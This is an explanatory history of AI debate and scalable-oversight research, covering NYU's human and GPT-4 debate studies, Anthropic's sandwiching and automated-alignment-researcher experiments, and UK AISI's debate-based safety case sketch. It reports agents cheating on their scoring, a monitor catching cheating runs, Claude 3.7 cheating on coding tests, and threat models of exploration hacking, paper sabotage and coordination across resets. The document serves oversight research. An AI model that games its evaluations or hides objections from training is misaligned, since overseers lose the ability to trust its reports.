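Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers for the group's first debate study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Each writer read a story, argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters, and added one to three quotations. When a judge picked the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

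One question asks what shows that Si Pond, a retiring space pilot, is humble. The right answer is that he doesn't realize he will be a celebrity at a fashionable bar, and the wrong one is his behavior at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that Si has no interest in status symbols, which sounds humble.

The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds with each story. Those who saw only the story were right about 62% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding quotations raised this to between 72% and 74%. Judges who saw both the quotations and the arguments scored between 68% and 72%, so adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

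Parrish and colleagues did not consider this strong evidence against debate in general. The two writers worked separately, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's case. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey had stopped trusting the arguments and ignored them. The time limit was artificial, although pilot tests with 60 to 120 seconds gave similar results.

A second 2022 paper, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues), added counterarguments. In one story, an alien ship is trying to deliver its human passengers unharmed to its masters. The writer defending the wrong answer said the masters were probably bounty hunters, because bounty hunters want their captives undamaged. The counterargument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

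This time the researchers kept only the better-performing half of 32 trial judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges could also abstain. When the scoring mildly encouraged abstaining, they were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and counterarguments, and 74.8% with quotations alone. When it strongly encouraged abstaining, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate doesn't help with reading comprehension but might still help with other work, such as highly technical tasks. Bowman remained optimistic about debate, though not in a format with so little time and discussion.

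### Hiring the debate team

The 2023 study used the same stories but changed almost everything else. The researchers recruited 12 undergraduates from NYU's competitive debate team, whom Michael (2024) described in *Empirical Progress on Debate* as "half of the NYU debate team". Six members of the research team and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning also took part. Participants both debated and judged.

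Judges never saw the story, only the arguments and the quotations that debaters chose. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could then ask questions, state how likely each answer was, and either stop or pay a small penalty for another round. If $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the judge's score was

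$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. A judge who continues for two rounds and ends up 90% sure scores about −0.25 if right and −3.4 if wrong. Judges therefore do best by reporting what they believe and stopping when they are unlikely to learn much from another round. Participants competed for the best average score, but their hourly pay didn't depend on it.

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023, all with human judges. In some, GPT-4 played the debaters or the consultant.

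| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Calibration error | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Calibration error is the average gap between how sure judges said they were and how often they were right, so 0.11 means a gap of 11 percentage points. Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge did better than someone who said 50% and stopped immediately. Even in human debate, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

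The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.04, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and rose to 0.049 when the researchers adjusted for differences between judges. They also did not develop the consultancy condition until June, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants had changed by then.

The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. If the judge asked for evidence for the other answer, the consultant could say that the story contained none. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote that evidence.

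In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to leave out important evidence less often, and more skilled consultants to hide evidence better. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too, and about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition is little evidence for such a prediction.

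GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it was a dishonest consultant and 74% when it was an honest one. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters.

Michael and colleagues note, among other limits, that they tested only questions about fiction, on which judges had no strong opinions beforehand. The debaters' advantage was access to the text, and the result may not carry over to debaters who reason better than the judge. The dishonest debaters may also have missed strategies that would have beaten the honest ones. Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem, perhaps because a quotation can settle a dispute about a story. Barnes and Christiano's physics debaters had no comparable way to settle disputes.

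The project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. In his slides for a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman called it a "fairly intensive many-month effort" and doubted that many easy gains remained on QuALITY. NYU researchers had by then built a harder test, GPQA, whose graduate-level science questions are difficult even for scientists from other fields who can search the web. Bowman thought that full demonstrations of AI debate on GPQA would require better models.

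### Training models to debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to win debates. They first trained it on transcripts of NYU's human debates and of GPT-4 debates from a later study in the same setting. They trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts from both studies. Without this training, the judge sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

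The debater then practiced against itself:

1. Two copies debated a question. Whenever it was the turn of the copy in training, it wrote two alternative speeches.
2. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each speech.
3. The judge's final confidence in that copy's answer became the reward for the speech.
4. The model learned to favor the speech with the higher reward.

Ordinary preference training records only which of two outputs is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If $r(y_0)$ and $r(y_1)$ are the rewards for two speeches, they trained the model to prefer the first with probability

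$$P(y_0 \succ y_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\,(r(y_0)-r(y_1))}}$$

with $\gamma = 7$ for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the model learns to prefer the first about 80% of the time.

The trained model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained model than with the starting version. The gain is small but highly statistically significant ($p < 10^{-6}$). It is encouraging because the researchers rewarded the model only for winning, not for leading the judge to the right answer. Training a consultant in the same way made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

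After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. The consultant seemed to quote less, and by the end of training, 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' new skills also worked on a different judge, GPT-4o, much more reliably than the consultant's, apparently because the consultant had learned to exploit the particular judge used to train it.

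To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues tested setups with only some of debate's features. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was 68% accurate with an ordinary consultancy. Averaging the judge's verdicts from two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised accuracy to 72%. Accuracy was 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together, even though neither consultant had seen the other's. It was 77% with debate, in which each side could reply to the other.

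Debates with a single turn, which left no chance for rebuttal, worked as well as debates with two. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal. The experiment gives little evidence for Irving and colleagues' proposal that debate works by exposing lies. Small models may be bad at rebuttal, or the judge may not have used it.

### Why the 2022 and 2023 results differ

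Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit when the earlier studies had not. Their debates could always go another round, so anyone who lied might have to defend the lie later. Judges could ask about whatever confused them. Judges also couldn't see the story, so they had to rely on the debaters, while the 2022 judges could skim the story and ignore the arguments.

Skill and incentives may also have mattered. The 2023 debaters practiced for months and met to discuss debates that had gone wrong. The 2022 writers never faced a live opponent, though the researchers rated the arguments in the two-turn study above 7 out of 10 on average. The 2023 judges earned an hourly wage, while the Mechanical Turk judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, which rewarded accuracy but also encouraged them to hurry.

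Nobody at NYU varied these factors one at a time, but the later experiments suggest that hiding the text mattered most. Arnesen and colleagues' debates had at most two turns, no questions from the judge and a small model as debater, yet they still beat consultancy. Kenton and colleagues' results at DeepMind also suggest this, since debate helped judges mainly when the article was hidden.

The studies also used different comparisons. In 2022 the researchers compared arguments and quotations with quotations alone. In 2023 they compared debate with consultancy, and no judges saw only the debaters' quotations. Those quotations alone might have helped judges as much as the full debates did, so the 2023 result doesn't overturn the earlier one. The amount of quotation can't explain debate's advantage, since human consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters combined. But consultants quoted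 for only one answer, while judges in the 2022 studies and the 2023 debates saw quotations for both.

### Where the researchers went

In his 2024 talk, Michael said that models were still not very good at debating or judging. He expected debate to need as much investment as companies put into RLHF, and thought that organizations with plenty of people and computing power might be best placed to do it. The NYU group did not have those resources, and had needed nearly a year to run 413 sessions.

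Bowman led the NYU Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024 and now works at Anthropic, on long-term leave from the university, according to the Foresight Institute's profile page, *Samuel Bowman*. At first he kept advising research at NYU but took no new students. Michael went to the data company Scale AI, where he headed a safety lab that advertised for scalable oversight researchers. He has since moved to Meta, where he says he works on AI safety, evaluation and alignment, and he still lists debate among his main interests.

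The NYU group appears to have stopped working on debate after the self-play paper of September 2024. Anthropic was already using some of the group's ideas by then. Ansh Radhakrishnan's experiments there, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, drew on an agenda that NYU and Anthropic researchers had developed together.

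## Anthropic's oversight research, 2021–2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to The Decoder, they objected to OpenAI's more commercial direction after Microsoft got involved in 2019. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former head of safety, had co-written both 2018 papers, on debate and on amplification. Amanda Askell, who had joined Irving in arguing for testing debate on people, also moved to Anthropic. But the papers' first authors, Irving and Christiano, went elsewhere. Samuel Bowman of New York University, a newcomer, led Anthropic's 2022 oversight study.

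In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that its founders thought AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade. Scalable oversight was then one of the research areas it was most excited about. Bowman, Ansh Radhakrishnan and Tamera Lanham worked on debate at Anthropic. Jan Leike has led a second team since May 2024.

### People with an unreliable assistant

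Cotra had proposed sandwiching in 2021, but nobody had tried it. Bowman and colleagues wanted to find out whether the models of 2022 were good enough for such experiments. They hired ten people through the data-labeling company Surge AI to answer hard multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant that often made mistakes.

Five participants answered questions from MMLU, which draws largely on practice exams in school, university and professional subjects. The other five answered questions about stories from QuALITY, the reading test from Bowman's group in New York. They had five minutes per question, although reading a story properly takes 15 to 30 minutes. The assistant had the full text. Everyone answered 100 questions with the assistant and then 100 different ones without it.

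| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did unaided. On each task, they closed a little over a third of the gap between the model's best score and the experts' score.

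The participants worked out their own ways of checking the assistant. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On exam questions, some asked whether each answer was true or false, resetting the conversation every time so that the assistant couldn't stay consistent with its earlier answers. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the text.

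Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group because both did better than the model, and sandwiching needs people who know less than the model. One scored 84% on the exam questions without help, and the other scored 89% on the stories. The researchers admit that excluding them also made it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help.

The assistant also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. When the four voters' combined confidence was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, they were right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. Overseers who are wrong that often when nearly certain can't safely approve anything important.

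Bowman and colleagues presented the experiment mainly as a way to measure progress. They tested plain conversation, the simplest oversight method they could think of, and researchers could now run the same test with debate or recursive reward modeling instead. If a method keeps passing such tests on the first attempt, researchers have some reason to trust it on questions where no expert can grade the answers.

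Bowman and colleagues' experiment was easier than full sandwiching because participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could tell which techniques worked. Without an answer key, they would have had to decide for themselves when a technique was reliable enough. The researchers did not think plain conversation would be enough to oversee much more capable systems.

### Anthropic's version of debate

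By December 2023, debate was the main project in Bowman's joint work at NYU and Anthropic. In a talk that month, Bowman described a less structured form of debate than the one Irving and colleagues had proposed. In this version, the debaters and the judge talk freely, and the judge considers the whole conversation instead of narrowing the dispute to a single claim. If neither side gives a complete case, the judge can stay at 50–50, even if one side clearly argued better. Bowman was willing to leave many debates undecided as long as the verdicts judges did reach were right.

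This rule partly protects against obfuscated arguments, because the judge never has to accept an argument she can't check. But Bowman acknowledged that his version fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for a person, which is the case the 2018 proposal was meant to handle. He also worried that human judges may have blind spots that training can't remove.

Radhakrishnan tested a simple form of debate with Claude 2. Each debater wrote one essay about a QuALITY story without seeing the other's, and a judge that couldn't see the story chose between them. As he trained the debaters to win and the judge to pick correctly, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no essays stayed at about 67%. However, stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

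### Debating with more persuasive models

Debate training rewards winning, so if better debaters are mainly better at fooling the judge, training them will make oversight worse. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

They also used QuALITY, with two possible answers to each question, and the judges couldn't see the story. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. A tool marked every quotation that came from the story, and the judges knew to trust only those. As in the New York study, a lone consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater. The researchers recruited 30 human judges through an annotation company and ran a trial phase. Without using the correct answers, they kept the 21 judges who did best at agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions.

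| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (published estimate) |

Human judges who read a debate did almost as well as people who read the story. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference, although Michael and colleagues had suggested that such questioning might help explain their own positive result. Judges were at least 75% sure of their answers to 65% of the questions about the story, and 94% of those answers were right.

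To make a model more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model found most convincing. They made 20 debaters of varying skill this way, ran a tournament, and gave each debater an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

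so a debater rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time. Calculating the ratings requires only the judge's verdicts, so developers could use them on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Debaters won more often when they had the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive, so the judge was more accurate with stronger debaters. The judge was less accurate with stronger consultants. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made these models good at arguing for correct answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones. Consultants, unlike debaters, have no opponent to rebut those arguments.

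Khan and colleagues' results were some of the first evidence from language models that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, as Irving and colleagues had assumed. Khan and colleagues call this evidence weak. Their quotation tool prevented a lying debater from inventing quotations, and they concede that without it the debater could make up a different story to fit the false answer. The judge also lacked only information, not reasoning ability. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind later used a wider range of tasks and found that selecting more persuasive arguments did not help judges.

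Four of the ten authors worked at Anthropic, but people outside the company did most of the work. Akbir Khan of University College London led the project. John Hughes of the speech-recognition company Speechmatics ran the experiments with model judges, and Dan Valentine ran those with human judges. Both were in MATS, a training program for new AI safety researchers, which paid them for part of the project. Kshitij Sachan, who was at both Anthropic and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, helped build the software. Radhakrishnan, Bowman and Ethan Perez advised, and Perez, who was also affiliated with the nonprofit FAR AI, contributed many of the ideas.

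### Leike's team and automated research

When Leike arrived from OpenAI, he announced that his new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research" (Fortune, 2024). All three had also been part of the Superalignment plan. Bowman stayed and wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that he led a safety research group with a broad, long-term mandate.

The automated research has since produced several published studies. In *A3* (2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton presented an AI agent that finds ways to correct safety failures in language models with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI: how to train a strong model well on a weak model's labels.

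Two of the researchers, who included Leike, first spent seven days tuning four known methods for predicting which chat reply people prefer. The best method recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97% of the gap. Many of their ideas were simple. For example, training the strong model first on the examples where the weak model's confidence was highest, and then on all of them, closed 68% of the gap on its own.

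These models were small, however. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they applied it badly. The agents also cheated. On mathematics questions, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they could score well without using the weak model's labels.

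Wen and colleagues justify this work by saying they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them." They want agents to take over the well-defined problems so that people can spend time on vaguer ones.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the approach to ten common problems in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and revealing private information. Jan Hendrik Kirchner had been on the Superalignment team at OpenAI.

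For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. They could see one another's results. A separate program scored every method on three to five public tests. The score for each test is the share of the distance to perfection that the method covers:

$$\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

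A model that improves from 40% to 85% covers three-quarters of the distance to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method covers 80%, 80% and 10% of the distance on three tests, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. Methods were disqualified if they made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

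Anthropic reported that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The participants had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas. On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and avoided harming the model's other abilities.

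The agents could see their scores and try again, but the people never saw how their ideas performed. For this reason, Anthropic says it views the result "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence for a division of labor in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scores, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good, random error alone would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the method's true value.

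One of Anthropic's charts also makes the difference look larger than it was. On deception, it shows the agents covering 85% of the distance and human researchers covering 20%. But the human figure is the average of six proposals, while the agents' figure is the average of the best methods from several runs. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person must have come much closer to the agents than the chart shows.

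Human ideas did not help as starting points either. Chen and colleagues gave one human idea to each of 30 new runs, which did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Wen and colleagues had found that agents progressed faster when each started with a different research direction, but Chen and colleagues saw no benefit from giving five agents five different human ideas.

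The monitoring system found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 recorded runs, and the researchers excluded those. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the tests. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

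### How far the effort shifted

Debate was Bowman's main oversight project in 2023, while the 2026 studies by Zhang, Wen, Chen and their colleagues are all about AI agents doing alignment research. Judging by publications, Anthropic's effort has shifted a long way toward automation. But publications don't show how many people work on each subject, and Anthropic may still be doing unpublished work on debate. All three studies came at least partly from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers for a limited time, so people on temporary placements again did much of the work.

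Automating alignment research doesn't remove the need for oversight. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems because public tests can measure success, and they name scalable oversight as an example of research that is hard to supervise this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automating such hard-to-supervise research is dangerous. Even without trying to sabotage anything, AI agents could produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains a serious mistake that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then trust a system they had failed to align.

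Leike is more hopeful, arguing in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable." But he notes that early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7, showed worrying behavior such as cheating on coding tests.

### What Anthropic uses in training

Anthropic trained the assistant in Bowman's 2022 experiment with ordinary human feedback. In December of that year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the company described a method called Constitutional AI, in which an AI system provides part of the feedback by following a list of written principles. It has two stages:

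1. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its own answer in light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning.

In the original version, people still judged which answers were more helpful, while AI feedback replaced their judgments about harm. Anthropic says it uses this method to train Claude.

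Constitutional AI is a form of AI-assisted supervision that was used in a commercial product within a few years. It saves human labor and lets developers state their rules openly, but it doesn't give people a way to check work they can't understand. A principle against endangering patients would not reveal the clock error in the hospital's booking program. The AI grader would have to detect the error itself, with no opponent to point it out.

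Anthropic has also tested its automated researchers on a commercial model. It had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to train an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 found a method within 60 hours that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The method used about 2,400 training examples, and the company claims it was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. Chen and colleagues caution that they measured only those ten problems, so the result doesn't show that so little training would be enough for alignment in general.

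There is no comparable public evidence for debate. Anthropic's published debate experiments used reading-comprehension questions with known answers. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier lab using such methods in production.

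## The UK AI Security Institute's debate agenda, 2024–2026

When Irving started at the UK's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, most of its technical staff were testing models for dangerous capabilities and checking how well safeguards worked. Before joining, he had asked what he would do there if other people already had the testing covered. He was asked for his own ideas and listed topics on a whiteboard. Irving says he then spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In February 2025 the institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute (AISI).

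The institute came to debate through its work on safety cases. While models are weak, a developer can argue that they are not capable of serious harm, and tests can support this. Once they are capable, the developer has to argue either that monitoring and restrictions would stop them or that they would not try. In *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the institute expects monitoring and restrictions to become unreliable above some level of capability, because the work gets too hard for human auditors. That leaves an argument about what the system is trying to do. Irving had joined partly to inform governments about AI risks, and a government can't judge such an argument from a company without knowing what a good one looks like. Debate was an obvious place to start because there are theorems about what debate training rewards.

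### Splitting the problem up for outsiders

AISI's new Alignment Team had two jobs in April 2025, writing safety cases and funding other people's research (Pfau, 2025). In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, team member Jacob Pfau described the usual practice as training models on tasks with checkable answers, using them on other tasks, and hoping that it works out. He thought tests alone could not cover every case, and that a full proof of a model's good behavior seemed too hard. The team wanted something in between: a proof that a training game rewards honesty once training has settled, and evidence that it has settled.

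The team published its agenda, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, in May 2025. It planned to sketch a safety case for a promising method, look for gaps, and turn each gap into a problem that a complexity theorist or a cognitive scientist could work on without knowing the rest of the argument. It would then pay researchers in these fields to solve the problems. The team described most of the problems as independent and estimated that the existing ones alone could support a tenfold increase in the number of theorists working on alignment.

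This plan assumes that money can fix the staff shortage and that the research gaps are as separate as they appear. Ought's volunteers made progress on programming puzzles when someone left them a self-contained task, and the Alignment Team hoped to write such tasks for a whole research field.

The team started with honesty because a deceptive system could hide whatever its overseers most need to know, and because honesty is easier to define than good behavior in general. One reader of the agenda didn't expect debate to work but was glad that solving many of the subproblems would be useful anyway. The team replied that writing the sketch had made one subproblem, exploration hacking, look like a larger part of the overall problem than it had before.

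### Four claims and what each one lacks

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs in a data center with no outside connection. It gets a question, works for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results. The company has trained the system through debate and has to defend four claims.

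**The models have learned to play well.** Training should have reached a point where neither debater could do much better by playing differently. Flat training curves are some evidence of this, but a model might keep them flat on purpose. To hide a good objection from people, it can avoid ever trying that objection, so that training never rewards it. This is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues list several ways to try to detect it, such as training one debater further while the other stays fixed and seeing whether the fixed one's score drops, but they say they don't currently know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap. They also lack good evidence that ordinary training can find the right strategies in a reasonable time. The best evidence they offer is that computers can quickly solve much simpler games, in which every strategy fits in a table.

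**The game rewards correct answers.** Nobody can check the system's answers directly, so the sketch compares them with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible line of argument and has a judge rule on each one. The company must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure is usually right. The first part requires a debate protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. The second part has more holes:

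- A good researcher's sense of which experiment to run next may not break down into steps that a judge can check.
- A debater might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, as the liars in OpenAI's physics debates did with "the iceberg". Cross-examination would catch this, but AISI's protocol doesn't include it.
- Human judges may share a bias. Random mistakes should average out during training, but a shared bias would teach the system to exploit it. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the whole case.
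- Debate can only approximate the full procedure, so small errors must not change the answer. The sketch leaves the space for evidence on this point blank.

**Behavior stays similar in deployment.** A system might behave well in training and differently once deployed. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose that the company keep training it during deployment, holding a debate about each of its answers and actions and regularly retraining it on the results. This claim needs the least new research, but the company would still have to show that it retrains often enough and updates every copy. Retraining also works only if a few mistakes between updates can't do much damage, so it isn't enough where a single action could be disastrous.

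**Being right most of the time is enough.** Suppose that a run involves 10,000 actions and debate keeps the error rate to 0.1%. The system then takes about ten bad actions per run. If sabotaging a paper requires at least fifty, a single run is unlikely to include enough. But there is no good reason yet to believe that the threshold is that high. It might fall as continued training makes the system more capable. A paper might also mislead through true statements, which a debate about whether it contains false ones would miss. And copies of the system might find a way to coordinate across resets, spreading the sabotage over many runs.

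Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They wrote it to find out what research is missing, so its gaps are useful.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally. In industries with a long history of safety engineering, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers tend to write one to justify a system they have already built. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because the sketch covers both training and deployment. But Buhl and colleagues consider only one way of causing harm in detail, leaving out malicious code and escape from the data center.

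### How prover-estimator debate works

The first version of the protocol that the sketch relies on appeared a month later, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025). Unlike doubly-efficient debate, which the same three researchers had developed, the new protocol doesn't require a debater to write out the whole argument.

In the original debate game, Bob has to find the flaw in Alice's argument, which is why obfuscated arguments beat him. In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to say where he is wrong:

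1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the answer is to be yes.
2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

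Alice scores points when Bob is wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points when he is wrong in the other direction. Before the last round, this means catching him in an inconsistency, for example if he calls a claim unlikely but then gives subclaims that would make it likely. In the last round, Bob's probability $p$ meets the judge's verdict $v$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said the probability was too low, she scores

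$$v - p$$

and if she said it was too high, she scores the opposite. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Alice has written a booking program in ten parts and claims that every part is correct. The program failed a test, so she and the other debater, Bob, both know that one part contains an error, but neither can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob has a one-in-ten chance of naming the faulty part, so Alice's false claim goes unrefuted 90% of the time.

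Under the new rules Bob says that the program as a whole has no chance of being correct and that each part is 90% likely to be. These numbers fit together, because he believes that exactly one of the ten parts is wrong. Alice now has to pick a part. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the part is correct and loses 0.9 when it isn't. On average she gets

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

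Saying "too high" also gets her zero on average. Hiding the error no longer helps her, because she doesn't know where it is either. If she knew, she could beat Bob's 90%, but the protocol assumes Bob is a similar model with similar knowledge, so he would have given that part a low probability.

Alice also needs a reason to tell the truth, so the protocol gives her a small reward at the start if Bob agrees with her answer. Bob then has a reason to disagree with true claims, and the later rounds have to penalize him for doing so.

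Suppose Alice says most of ten studies support a drug, and in fact all ten do. To deny this consistently, Bob has to treat about half the studies as flawed, which means giving at least one a probability of 50% or less. Alice picks that study, says "too low", and gains at least 0.5. But if her claim is a ten-step proof and every step is correct, Bob can reject the conclusion by giving each step 90%, as he did with the faulty program, and Alice gains only 0.1.

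The table uses the scoring rules from the 2026 version of the paper, with one round of splitting and a starting reward of 0.25. It shows Alice's average score if she says her claim is true.

| Alice's claim | Bob agrees | Bob disagrees | What Bob prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sound studies, and a majority is enough | 0.25 | 0.5 | To agree, correctly |
| Ten program parts, one with a hidden error | At least 0.25 | 0 | To disagree, correctly |
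| Ten correct steps, and all are necessary | 0.25 | 0.1 | To disagree, wrongly |

The last row shows why the protocol needs a stability assumption. In plain words, slight doubts about the individual subclaims must not add up to a serious doubt about the conclusion. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

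where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. The ten studies have $\rho = 2$, because Bob has to be off by 50% on each to overturn the majority. The ten-step proof has $\rho = 10$. If only two-thirds of the studies support the drug, $\rho$ is 4. Developers choose how much instability to allow when they set the rewards. They could set them to accept the ten-step proof, but the gap between the rewards for honesty and lying shrinks with every round. After three rounds, they would need on the order of 1,000 debates to see a useful training signal, compared with about eight when $\rho$ is 2.

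Bob, the estimator, can reject a true argument if it is too unstable. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore describe stability as necessary for the method to be useful but not for it to be safe. They show that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving aren't sure that a human judge could tell.

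### A corrected proof

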